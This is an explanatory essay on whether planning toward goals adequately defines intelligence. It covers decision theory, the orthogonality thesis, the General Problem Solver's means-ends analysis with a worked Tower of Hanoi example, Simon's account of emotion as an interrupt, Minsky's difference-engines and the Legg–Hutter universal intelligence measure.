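# Is planning toward goals an adequate definition of intelligence?

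## What the definition says and what the objection claims

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed dozens of definitions of intelligence but haven't agreed on one. A common definition is the ability to plan, which means working out what different actions would lead to and choosing the one that reaches a goal. Critics object that this definition leaves out much of what human minds do, because human goals come from hunger, pain, the wish to be distinct from others, and other sources that are not reasoning.

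Planning requires a goal, a model of the world that can be used to predict what each action would bring about, and a comparison of those actions. Suppose a woman with a toothache has a dentist's appointment at nine. At a quarter past eight she can take the bus, which makes her late about one morning in five, or cycle, which gets her there on time, though the forecast gives a 40 per cent chance of rain. She already has a goal, which is to get the tooth treated. Her model is her knowledge of buses, bicycles and weather, which she uses to predict the result of each action. She then compares the two and chooses to cycle.

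Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has a compact rule for the comparison:

chosen action = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | s, a) × V(o)

The letter s stands for the situation as the agent knows it, a for an action open to her, and o for a possible outcome. P(o | s, a) is her model's probability of outcome o if she takes action a in situation s. V(o) is a number for how much she values that outcome, and it is the only part of the formula that represents her goal. Σₒ means multiplying probability by value for every possible outcome and adding up the results, which gives the action's expected value. argmaxₐ picks the action with the highest expected value.

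Suppose arriving on time and dry is worth 10 to her, arriving on time but wet 7, and arriving late 0. The bus then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and the bicycle 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 8.8, so she cycles. If the dentist is relaxed about lateness and arriving late is worth 5, the bus's expected value rises to 9 and she should take it. Whether arriving late is worth 0 or 5 has to be determined by something other than the rule.

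The rule is also an ideal of how a rational person should decide. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) point out that people often decide otherwise, so the rule predicts human behaviour poorly. Computer scientists nonetheless used it as their template for a rational machine.

### Planning well and getting results

The woman's neighbour goes to the same dentist. He cycles there out of habit, without considering the forecast, and arrives just as punctually. Whether he has shown as much intelligence as she has depends on which of two definitions we use, and people often confuse the two.

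The planning definition is a claim about how a system works, namely that an intelligent system chooses its actions by working out their consequences in advance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives a clear version in *The Superintelligent Will*, describing intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning". On this view, the neighbour's trip shows little.

The goal-achievement definition concerns what a system achieves, by whatever means. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, count a system as generally intelligent to the degree that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different surroundings. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew a similar idea from more than seventy earlier definitions and turned it into a formula. Under this definition, habit, instinct and calculation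 count equally if they produce the same success over the same range of goals and surroundings.

The two definitions have different weaknesses. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026), a podcaster who writes about AI, recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains. The person replied that the world's most powerful politicians must then be its most intelligent people. Patel came to agree that he had defined power, and that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that power comes mostly from authority and trust that get many people to cooperate. A defender of the definition can answer that it requires success in many environments, and that Stalin might have achieved little without a party and a police force. The planning definition does not need this defence, because it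 is based on how well people plan rather than the position they hold. Its weakness is that people can plan superbly and still fail, or succeed repeatedly without a plan.

Results alone cannot show whether someone planned for an outcome or reached it by luck. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, illustrates this with the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could have more sweets if they put off eating. A child who ends up with more may have foreseen the larger reward or stumbled into it. An observer who counts only marshmallows cannot tell which, but the planning definition depends on the difference.

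A current theory that puts planning near its centre comes from the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*. He divides the ability to accomplish goals into solving and planning. Solving means reducing uncertainty at the step immediately ahead, as in finding one good move at chess. Planning means breaking a complex goal into a sequence of subgoals and weighing one sequence against another. His general equation, stripped of its subscripts, is

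I = U × (α + β × A), with α + β = 1

U measures solving, as the share of the available information that the system gained at each step, weighted by how much the step contributed to the goal. Its maximum is 1. A measures planning, by comparing the route the system took with the best possible route. The positive constants α and β set how much planning matters. Because U multiplies everything else, a system that plots a perfect route but solves none of the steps scores zero. A system that solves every step, and whose steps together complete the goal, scores at least α, no matter how roundabout its route is.

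Hochberg also states this conclusion in words. He says that solving is enough for some goals, and that the ability to spot the best path may not be necessary and is never sufficient. He therefore only partly accepts a planning view. The equations are a framework with predictions still to be tested, and he does not specify the sizes of α and β.

### The objection from the origin of goals

The woman did not reason her way to minding the toothache. It hurt, and because it hurt she wanted it to stop. Relief was her final goal, something she wanted for itself. Reaching the surgery by nine was an instrumental goal, which she wanted only because it served the other. Her planning explains the instrumental goal completely and the final goal not at all. The objection generalises from cases like hers:

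1. The planning definition takes the goal as given. Intelligence, so defined, starts work once a goal is in place.
2. Human final goals come largely from non-rational sources, that is, from causes of wanting that are not themselves reasons or inferences. Hunger and pain are examples, and so is the wish to be someone distinct from others, which the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu has stressed.
3. These sources shape much of the behaviour that people ordinarily call intelligent.
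4. An adequate definition of intelligence has to cover that behaviour, including the forming of goals.
5. So the planning definition is not adequate.

"Non-rational" does not mean "irrational". Wanting a toothache to stop is perfectly sensible. The point is only that an ache is not an argument.

Premise 2 has good support for bodily needs. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces goals to the fact that living things must keep rebuilding themselves or die. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water, whereas a river that dries up does nothing to refill itself. Natural selection removed the lineages that made fatal choices and left the survivors with internal stand-ins for selection, which the psychologist Donald Campbell named "vicarious selectors". For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it, without needing to know anything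 about toxins. The paper synthesizes existing theory and reports no new experiments. Its account is most convincing for thirst, taste and pain, and it is less clear how far it applies to a liking for music or a longing to stand out.

Heylighen also shows how much premise 1 leaves out of the definition by taking V(o) as given. Someone buying an ordinary household object may care about its price, safety, looks and durability, the effort involved, and the livelihood of the seller. Even with a list of 24 such criteria, he argues, nobody could say exactly how an object scores for elegance, or whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times. People apply most of their values without knowing that they have them.

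The objection has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that people do plan, and are intelligent in doing so, but the definition is incomplete because it does not explain where goals come from. The strong form is that much intelligent human behaviour is not the pursuit of a goal at all. An Effective Altruism Forum post on *social agency* illustrates the strong form with someone near the end of high school who starts looking at colleges. Describing this as planning for long-term goals stretches the words. It is more natural to say that looking at colleges is the normal thing to do, that no other option occurs to the student, or that it is what the kind of person they want to be would do. The post tentatively suggests that all human behaviour may be like this in subtler ways.

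That last step is a conjecture, and the example used to illustrate it can be read another way. Perhaps the school leaver does have a goal, which is to fit in. Whether that reply is fair depends on what "goal" means. If a goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, the reply can be tested. One test is to close off one route to college and see whether the student finds another. A second is to see whether the student forgets about college if all their friends take apprenticeships instead. If so, college was never the goal, though fitting in might have been, and that can be tested too. A defender who skips the tests and supplies a new hidden goal for every awkward case makes the definition empty, because no behaviour could then count against it.

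### The standard reply

Most defenders of the planning definition accept premise 2 but reject premise 4. They can draw on David Hume, who held in the eighteenth century that reason serves the passions. On his view, a belief, even one about what it would be good to do, does not move anyone to act without a desire. The woman can work out by reasoning that the dentist will end the pain, but reasoning cannot make her mind the pain. If Hume is right, we should expect final goals to have a non-rational origin, and this is not a problem for a theory of reasoning.

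The modern form of the reply is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated to think about artificial minds. He writes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, almost every point would be a possible agent. An enormously capable machine might have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He claims only that such agents are possible, not that anyone could easily build one with whatever goals they chose.

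The thesis draws support from Hume's view that beliefs alone do not motivate, but it does not depend on that view. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, high intelligence might not bring those particular beliefs with it, or a mind might be so alien that it contains nothing like beliefs and desires. Bostrom also uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is wholly indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. This man would schedule a painful dental procedure for a Tuesday, and he might plan it very efficiently. Parfit thinks the indifference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, and says only that the man need not be unintelligent, because his reasoning from ends to means could be faultless.

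Applied to the objection, the argument is that intelligence is skill at finding means, and this skill can serve almost any final goal. An agent's level of skill therefore doesn't depend on whether its goals came from a toothache, a childhood or a programmer. A definition of the skill may leave out the origin of goals. Bostrom himself accepts a version of premise 2, since he expects any evolved creature, including an alien, to have motives to do with food, injury and offspring. But he does not count those motives as part of its intelligence.

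Bostrom's orthogonality thesis decisively answers someone who thinks that a goal born of pain spoils the planning that follows, but it is weaker against premise 4 than it looks. Bostrom stipulates that "intelligence" means roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. The thesis is very plausible given that stipulation, but it cannot show that the stipulation captures what intelligence is. Being able to drive anywhere does not rule out a separate skill of deciding where to go. Similarly, even if every goal is compatible with every degree of skill at achieving goals, forming and revising them might be a further skill.

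The reply therefore assumes that choosing goals is not part of intelligence. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a proposal for governing how AI systems optimise, makes this assumption explicit. It says that "Intelligence accepts a goal and optimizes within it", and treats whether the goal deserves pursuit as a separate question of wisdom. This distinction may be useful to engineers, but it concedes to the weak form of the objection that something important, here called wisdom, lies outside the definition.

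Müller and Cannon reject the assumption. They accept orthogonality for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to reason in the service of a given goal, but argue that human general intelligence also includes the ability to reflect on goals. A person brought up to count grains of sand could think about that aim and give it up, and people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision. Extending orthogonality to this wider kind of intelligence will require new arguments.

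In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues that an agent needs a standard of "better" to ask whether a different goal would be better, and that its only standard is its present goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will judge any other goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, and will nearly always keep the goal it has. Its reflection on goals is therefore still reasoning about means. Häggström says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and he suggests that human flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion about what we want rather than of superior intelligence.

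The argument works for an agent with one clear final goal. Häggström admits it is debatable whether humans have final goals at all, and without one there is no standard to judge by. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a brilliant paperclip machine couldn't realize that preserving ecosystems is a worthier aim. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for that reason had never had paperclips as its final goal, and had only been making them until something worthier turned up. As in the school leaver example, this explains the change by assuming a hidden goal, which keeps the theory consistent but doesn't show that the change was a result of planning.

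Heylighen's criticism is different. He thinks intelligence cut off from values could not work in practice, because of what AI researchers call the frame problem. Any action has far too many consequences for a finite mind to evaluate, so it needs values to pick out the few that matter. The woman, for example, never considered what cycling would do to her tyres over ten years. If he is right, the contents of V(o) affect how well an agent can search for means, and the two axes are not so independent. But his claim is about what physical systems can compute, while Bostrom's is about what is possible in principle. Heylighen's argument also supports the objection less than one might expect, because he holds that language models (AI systems trained on human text) absorb human values from that text and so can identify what is relevant without a body to keep alive. By his account, then, a mind can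 use values intelligently without having got them from hunger or pain.

### How to judge a definition

No measurement can settle what the word "intelligence" must mean, so both sides can keep arguing like this for a long time. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had the same problem with "probability" in the mid-twentieth century. He proposed to treat such a definition as replacing a loose everyday concept with an exact one, and to ask whether the replacement is satisfactory and whether it is more so than its competitors. Chen applies Carnap's four criteria to definitions of intelligence, and credits an earlier paper by Pei Wang with introducing them to the subject.

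The first criterion, similarity to ordinary use, requires the new concept to fit most of the cases in which people already use the word. Chen's example of a definition that fails this criterion is intelligence as speed over 100 metres, though it would be easy to apply. Exactness requires rules of use precise enough to tie the concept to the rest of science. Chen faults the definition of intelligence as complex problem solving for inexactness, because what counts as complex varies between people, and varies more between people and machines. Fruitfulness is the power to support general laws. Chen checks it by asking whether researchers can afford to test for the concept, and whether a high score on the test goes with good performance outside it. Carnap thought the last criterion, simplicity, should decide only between concepts that do about equally well on the rest.

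The criteria can conflict, and Carnap did not want similarity to win every time. The everyday word "fish" once included whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excluded them, a change justified because the narrower concept entered into so many more biological laws. A defender can answer the weak form of the objection in a similar way. He can say that people loosely associate the origin of goals with intelligence, but that a good theory of intelligence should leave it to another field, just as the zoologists' concept of fish left out whales. Pointing out that the definition omits the origin of goals does not refute him, but he does need evidence that the narrower concept explains and predicts enough to justify what it excludes.

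Chen examines six definitions of intelligence: test scores, complex problem solving, maximising reward, adaptation to an environment, efficient learning, and prediction. Chen's own proposal builds on prediction. Planning is not among the six, so Chen gives no ready verdict on it. If the planning definition includes the rule for expected value, it should do well on exactness and simplicity. Its adequacy then depends on similarity and fruitfulness, which require judgement and on which careful readers may disagree.

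Planning is necessary for intelligence if nothing counts as intelligent without it, so a clear case of intelligent behaviour with no looking ahead would be evidence against that claim. Planning is sufficient if whatever plans well is thereby intelligent, so the counterexample would be a person or machine that works out consequences well and still behaves in a way nobody would call intelligent. Because Carnap tolerates some departure from ordinary use, a counterexample weakens the definition much more if it comes from the middle of ordinary use than from the edge. Planning could still be relevant to intelligence even if it were neither necessary nor sufficient. Hochberg already denies that it is sufficient and doubts that it is always necessary, but he keeps it in his theory because a system that plans reaches complex goals by a shorter route and with fewer surprises.

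## The General Problem Solver and intelligence as planning

In 1957 the American researchers Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon began building the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program that put the planning definition into practice. A user described the present situation, the goal and the available actions, and the program worked out a sequence of actions to reach the goal. In *GPS*, a chapter of his textbook on AI programming, Peter Norvig calls the ambition grandiose, since a single program was supposed to solve any suitably described problem. He also quotes Simon's announcement that "there are now in the world machines that think".

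GPS was built on the assumption that every action had a known result and that a situation either matched the goal or did not, so it did not multiply probabilities by values. But like the woman choosing between the bus and the bicycle, it had a goal and a model of what each action would do, and it used the model before acting.

GPS was also a theory of human thinking. From 1955 onward, Newell aimed to understand the human mind by simulating it on computers, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (1997). Psychologists therefore had reason to ask how much of the mind GPS left out.

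### Means-ends analysis

Newell and Simon (1958), in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, gave an early account of the program. Its main method, means-ends analysis, has four steps:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and list the differences.
2. Pick the most serious difference.
3. Find an operator, meaning an action that changes the state, that reduces differences of this kind.
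4. Apply the operator if the state allows it. If something is in the way, make removing the obstacle a subgoal and go back to step 1 with the subgoal in place of the goal.

The Tower of Hanoi shows how this works. The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C. In its smallest interesting version, three disks are stacked on peg A, with the largest at the bottom and the smallest on top. The player must move the whole stack to peg C one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Every disk on the wrong peg is a difference, and the larger the disk, the more serious the difference.

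At the start all three disks are on the wrong peg. The most serious difference is the position of the large disk, and the operator that would remove this difference moves the disk from A to C. The program cannot apply that operator yet, because the other two disks are on top, so it sets a subgoal of getting them both onto B. For this subgoal, the more serious difference is the position of the medium disk. The small disk is on top of that one, so the program sets a further subgoal of moving the small disk to C. Nothing prevents this move, so the program, having set two subgoals, can now move its first disk.

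| Move | Reason | Peg A | Peg B | Peg C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small to C | It covers the medium disk | large, medium | empty | small |
| 2. Medium to B | It covers the large disk | large | medium | small |
| 3. Small to B | It occupies C, where the large disk must go | large | medium, small | empty |
| 4. Large to C | This removes the most serious difference | empty | medium, small | large |
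| 5. Small to A | It covers the medium disk | small | medium | large |
| 6. Medium to C | This removes the next difference | small | empty | large, medium |
| 7. Small to C | This removes the last difference | empty | empty | large, medium, small |

Seven moves is the fewest possible. The third move takes the small disk off C, the peg where it must end up. Every solution has to move either the small or the medium disk off C, so a program that never moved a disk off its final peg would never finish. GPS can make the third move because it treats the large disk's position as more important than the small disk's.

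### What people had to supply

GPS was general in that the same method worked on very different tasks. George Ernst and Newell's 1969 book describes versions of the program that solved river-crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi, integrated mathematical expressions, proved theorems in logic and parsed sentences.

But for each task, people had to describe the states, write the operators and state the goal. They also had to list the kinds of difference, rank them by seriousness, and tell the program which operators reduced which differences. The ranking affects how many moves the program needs. If someone ranks the disks in the reverse order, with the small one as most serious, a program that follows this order puts the small disk on C, takes it off to get the medium disk there, puts it back, and then has to clear both disks off C before it can move the large one. This takes at least eleven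 moves instead of seven. Seeing that the large disk matters most is a good part of what a person works out when solving the puzzle, but GPS's users gave it that information.

The designers knew about this dependence. *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) discusses how to describe tasks to the program, and Newell, Shaw and Simon had proposed as early as 1960 that GPS might learn for itself which differences to look for, so people may not always have to supply them. But nothing in GPS favours one goal over another, such as a tower on C over a tower on A. If the user swaps the descriptions of the start and the goal, the program will move the tower back just as efficiently. This is a very small example of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. It also makes the first premise of the objection literally true of GPS, whose planning starts only after somebody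 has given it a goal.

### The cost of looking ahead

Three disks on three pegs allow only 27 arrangements, so a computer could solve the puzzle by trying everything. Trying everything becomes impractical for slightly larger problems. If b actions are available at each step, there are bᵈ sequences of d steps. With ten actions, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps, ten billion of ten steps, and 10²⁰ of twenty steps. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 3,200 years to check all the twenty-step sequences. A computer a thousand times faster could check sequences only three steps longer in the same time.

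Means-ends analysis reduces the work by ignoring actions irrelevant to the current difference. If it leaves two of the ten actions at each step, the number of twenty-step sequences falls to 2²⁰, or about a million, and the same computer checks them all in roughly a thousandth of a second. This reduction depends entirely on knowing which actions are relevant, and in GPS people supplied that knowledge. Newell and Simon concluded that intelligence consists largely in avoiding search. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture*, they described its task as averting exponential growth in the number of possibilities.

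A mathematical result makes it unlikely that a better general method will remove the difficulty. In 1994 the computer scientist Tom Bylander studied planning in a simple formal language, in which a situation is a list of statements that are each true or false, and an action requires some of them to hold and then changes others. Thirty statements give about a billion possible situations. Bylander proved that even deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is, in general, PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve all such problems in an amount of time that also grows only moderately.

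The proof is about the worst case, which people may rarely meet. Anyone who knows the trick of the Tower of Hanoi can solve it without considering alternatives. But if a person plans well on ordinary problems, the explanation has to include what they know about those problems, because general planning skill is not enough. A defender of the planning definition can count this knowledge as part of planning, but that is harder when the knowledge makes looking ahead unnecessary, as in later programs that act without any search.

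### Neisser's objection and Simon's reply

The psychologist Ulric Neisser made an early version of the objection in *Science* in 1963. He thought that anyone who expected machines to think as people do had misunderstood human thought, and he named three features of it that he found in no existing or planned program. Human thinking is part of a lifelong process of growth and contributes to that growth. It begins closely tied to feelings and never fully separates from them. And almost everything people do, including thinking, serves several motives at once.

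GPS lacks all three. It solves the Tower of Hanoi the same way the hundredth time as the first, and it never stops because of hunger or hurries because a friend is watching. Neisser's article is about machines imitating people, not about defining intelligence, so it supports the objection's claims about human minds but does not show that a definition of intelligence has to cover everything he lists.

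Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, conceded that the critics were right about existing programs. His example was a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street. Its top instruction calls routines for walking a block and crossing an intersection, which in turn call for steps with the left and right foot, so every step serves that one instruction. By contrast, a person giving a talk wants to inform the audience but also watches their faces and may be trying to please them, impress them or earn their love.

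Simon nevertheless thought that a system that does one thing at a time could serve many motives. The simplest way is a queue, in which a new goal waits until the current one ends. A queue only works if goals end, and Simon lists four ways they can: the system succeeds, finds something good enough, runs out of time, or runs out of methods to try. The system must also detect each need early enough to meet it. Hunger, for example, has to start well before starvation, and how long before depends on how much food the body stores and how long finding more will take.

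A single goal can also contain several motives. Simon's example is a gentleman who satisfies his hunger by dressing for dinner and eating, with a knife and fork, roast beef that somebody has cooked and paid for. All of these are conditions for a satisfactory dinner. Simon says that, for controlling behaviour in the short run, we could just as well call dining in a dinner jacket the goal as satisfying hunger. The chess programs of the time already worked this way, choosing moves by several criteria together, including the safety of their pieces and control of the centre.

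A queue of goals fails when one of them is urgent. A cyclist who queued every new goal would finish planning her route before reacting to the lorry pulling out in front of her. Simon therefore adds an interrupt mechanism, which he identifies with emotion. It monitors for urgent needs almost continuously and can set the current activity aside. A sudden noise, an anxious thought or a bodily need can trigger it. Thirst, for example, grows with the hours since the last drink, and when it passes a threshold it displaces whatever the person was doing.

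The theory sensibly predicts that emotion should be strongest when events are urgent, unexpected and unfamiliar. For example, a beginner on a bicycle who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road. With practice, talking and keeping upright become a single combined goal, and both the interruptions and the signs of emotion grow rarer. Simon thinks other people arouse so much emotion because they are the most active and unpredictable part of anyone's surroundings.

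Simon claimed to have met Neisser's points about motives and feelings, and he left growth for another paper. He was most successful on motives. The dinner example shows that a planner can respond to many considerations at once, and he is probably right that existing programs looked single-minded mainly because their programmers had given them so few criteria. But his theory doesn't explain where the criteria come from, or which should take priority when they conflict. For example, neither a queue nor a list of conditions settles whether a speaker should misinform an audience when that is the only way to please it.

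Simon answered only part of Neisser's objection about feelings. The interrupt explains how a toothache can take over from everything else, and it gives emotion a role in situations too urgent for planning. But interruptions are occasional, whereas Neisser had said that thinking never entirely loses its association with feeling. Under Simon's theory, someone calmly absorbed in a puzzle would have a motive but no emotion. Simon also separates the change of goals from the bodily arousal and felt emotion that follow it, and he largely ignores the last two. He admits in a footnote that the theory probably does not cover intense emotion in response to music. These omissions matter little if feelings only interrupt thinking, but later evidence from a patient with high test scores and failed plans suggests that feelings contribute more.

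Neisser's objection about growth was still unanswered in 1967, except for Simon's remarks on learning when to interrupt and how to respond. Psychologists later took up part of it. In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) accepted means-ends analysis as a general description of human cognition, but argued that it needed a notion of strength to explain why people improve with practice. His theory, ACT*, builds skills out of if-then rules. Newell spent his last decade on Soar, a more general system meant to overcome the inflexibility of the early programs. This work answers Neisser to the extent that growth means getting better at tasks, but it does less to explain how a child grows into an adult who cares about different things.

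Simon also writes in his reply that reward, punishment and motivation "install and replace goal systems". His complete thinker therefore combines a planner with something that does not plan but decides which goal the planner will work on. Defenders of the planning definition can compare this second part to a runner's heart, which is necessary for running but is not part of running skill. The comparison is not quite fair, because people can be good or bad at knowing when to drop one task for another, and on Simon's own account they improve at it through learning. We would ordinarily count that as part of acting intelligently, even though the interrupt itself does no planning.

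### Whether a goal is itself a mechanism

Simon treats motivation as what controls attention, and says little about what it is to have a goal. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought that GPS contained the answer. In *Part VI. Common Sense*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky (2005) argues that if we define a goal as something a person wants to achieve, we then have to explain wanting, and our definitions become circular, relying on words like "desire", "purpose" and "aim". He proposes instead that having a goal means running a process that has a description of some future situation, has various methods for reducing the differences between that situation and the present one, and keeps applying those methods. He calls this process a difference-engine.

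One of his examples is body temperature. A baby that is too hot sweats, pants and stretches out, and a baby that is too cold curls up and shivers. An adult who is too hot also starts to sweat without noticing. When the sweat begins to drip, the adult notices, thinks about how to escape the heat, and perhaps moves to an air-conditioned room. Reflexes and then deliberate thought have worked on the same difference.

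If Minsky is right, the bodily sources of human goals are less foreign to a machine like GPS than the objection suggests. A need for warmth and a plan for getting warm would be the same general type of process, though the need is inherited and the plan is worked out on the spot. His account also explains why closing off one route to college is a fair test of the school leaver's goal, since a difference-engine would try another route.

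But this kind of process is not planning. Minsky says that a difference-engine by itself cannot plan several steps ahead, so it cannot accept a loss now for a larger gain later. A child building an arch may place a block that brings the arch closer to completion but also makes it impossible to finish. GPS overcame this difficulty in the Tower of Hanoi only because its users had ranked the disks in a helpful order. Its designers also gave it a separate planning method, which solved a simplified version of a problem and used the solution as a guide to the full one. The baby manages without such a method. So a creature can pursue a goal quite resourcefully without planning, although it cannot plan without a goal.

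The account also leaves out some kinds of wanting. Someone who has given up all treatment for a chronic illness may still want to be well, though no process is working to bring that about. Minsky could reasonably distinguish this wish from an active goal, but such wishes affect what people think about and how they live.

Minsky's example of a journey shows how far the mechanism goes in explaining goals. Joan is in Boston and wants to present a proposal in New York the next day. She must reduce two differences, the 200 miles between the cities and the unfinished state of her presentation, and each becomes a subgoal. Flying would be quicker, but she takes the train because she can work during the four-hour trip. Reducing the distance explains why she travels, but not why she chooses the train, which depends on her wish not to waste time, or why she wants to present the proposal at all. Minsky's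 answer to why people have any goals is that evolution built brains that way, and that people without goals died out because they could not compete. This is a plausible explanation for wanting to keep warm, but it tells us very little about Joan's proposal. Minsky also grants that many things people do come from processes with no goal at all.

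## The Legg–Hutter measure and success at goals by any means

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". His definition does not mention planning. Minsky's baby, who curls up when it is cold, fits the definition to a small degree, because its body uses information about temperature to bring about a result, even though the baby does not plan.

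The word "computational" in McCarthy's definition excludes strength, money and rank, so in Patel's example of Stalin, it counts his skill at reading his rivals but not his police force. However, the definition doesn't explain how to separate skill from resources or how to add up success at different goals. Legg and Hutter quote it among the definitions closest to their own in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), and their formula deals with both problems.

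### The formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's present situation is. The agent is only a policy, a rule that maps everything it has observed so far to its next action. Its body, tools and allies belong to the environment, so two agents in the same environment have the same resources and differ only in how they choose. This is one way to isolate McCarthy's computational part.

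One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. Two fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so the best policy is to always guess one, which earns 50 cents a round on average. If the coins might be biased, a player who counts past results and adjusts the guess can do better.

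The formula adds up a policy's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σₑ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵉ⁾ × V(π, e)

Υ(π) is the intelligence of policy π, and V(π, e) is the policy's expected total reward in environment e. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. K(e) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes e. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K, because a very short program can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use.

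The sum covers the infinitely many environments that a program could describe, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit of K. They chose this weighting to favour agents that use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

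Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest descriptions are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, and two agents, A and B.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Third | 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A's score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.5875. B's is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.5375. A is rated more intelligent, although B does much better in two of the three environments and has the higher unweighted average. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to this bias in the full formula. Almost all environments have a K above 100, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that don't.

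The weighting has odd consequences. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A simple program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher. Legg and Hutter accept this because they want to measure generality. They also admit that people might not score very highly compared with some learning programs, because so much of the human brain deals specifically with input from human senses. If that is true, the formula would do badly on Carnap's criterion of similarity to ordinary use, since people are the clearest example of intelligence we have.

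### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. One programming language may have a single command for something that takes a page of code in another. To define K, Legg and Hutter therefore have to pick a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

Suppose someone picks a different reference machine, on which the first environment takes 3 bits to describe and the third takes 1. A's score falls to 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2875. B's rises to 0.125 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.725. B now scores far higher than A, although both agents behave as before.

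When mathematicians use K to measure the complexity of long strings, the choice of machine hardly matters. A translator program of fixed length lets one machine run another's programs, so the two values of K differ by at most a constant. A 100-bit translator adds almost nothing to a description a million bits long. But the formula uses K as an exponent, so adding a constant to K multiplies the weight by a constant factor. In the example, a difference of two bits changed the weights by a factor of four, enough to reverse the ranking. A difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

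Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, without that restriction, any policy a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, scores as close to the maximum as you like on some reference machine. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

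The machines in their proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that we should regard them as unnatural, but they could find no satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. One mathematician had tried to rank machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, and found that the procedure never settles on an answer. We could require a short translator between our machine and one we already trust, but then we have to justify trusting that one. The proofs show that the formula needs an outside judgement about which environments are simple, though they do not show that two sensible people would get very different rankings.

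### Planning in a formula that never mentions it

Nothing in the formula refers to planning, and Legg and Hutter say explicitly that they place no limits on how an agent works inside.

Legg and Hutter give an example in which, they say, an agent must plan ahead. An agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest or climb. Resting earns 1/32 in the first round and 1/64 in the second, for a total of 3/64. Climbing earns nothing in the first round, but the agent then slides down and earns 1/4 in the second, more than five times as much. An agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, except for an occasional random climb. An agent that looks two rounds ahead will climb, but an agent that always climbs out of habit earns just as much.

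Legg and Hutter distinguish intelligence from luck. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Anyone who says yes gets the note, so by the thirteenth note a sensible player has learned to say yes every time. Unknown to the player, the man will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A dim player who has noticed no pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter think the player who was shot acted more intelligently. Their formula can rank that player higher, because it adds up results over many environments, and following the pattern works in most simple ones. This partly answers Chen's complaint that a child might end up with more marshmallows by accident, since one accident adds little to the total. But the total doesn't show whether reliable success comes from habit or foresight.

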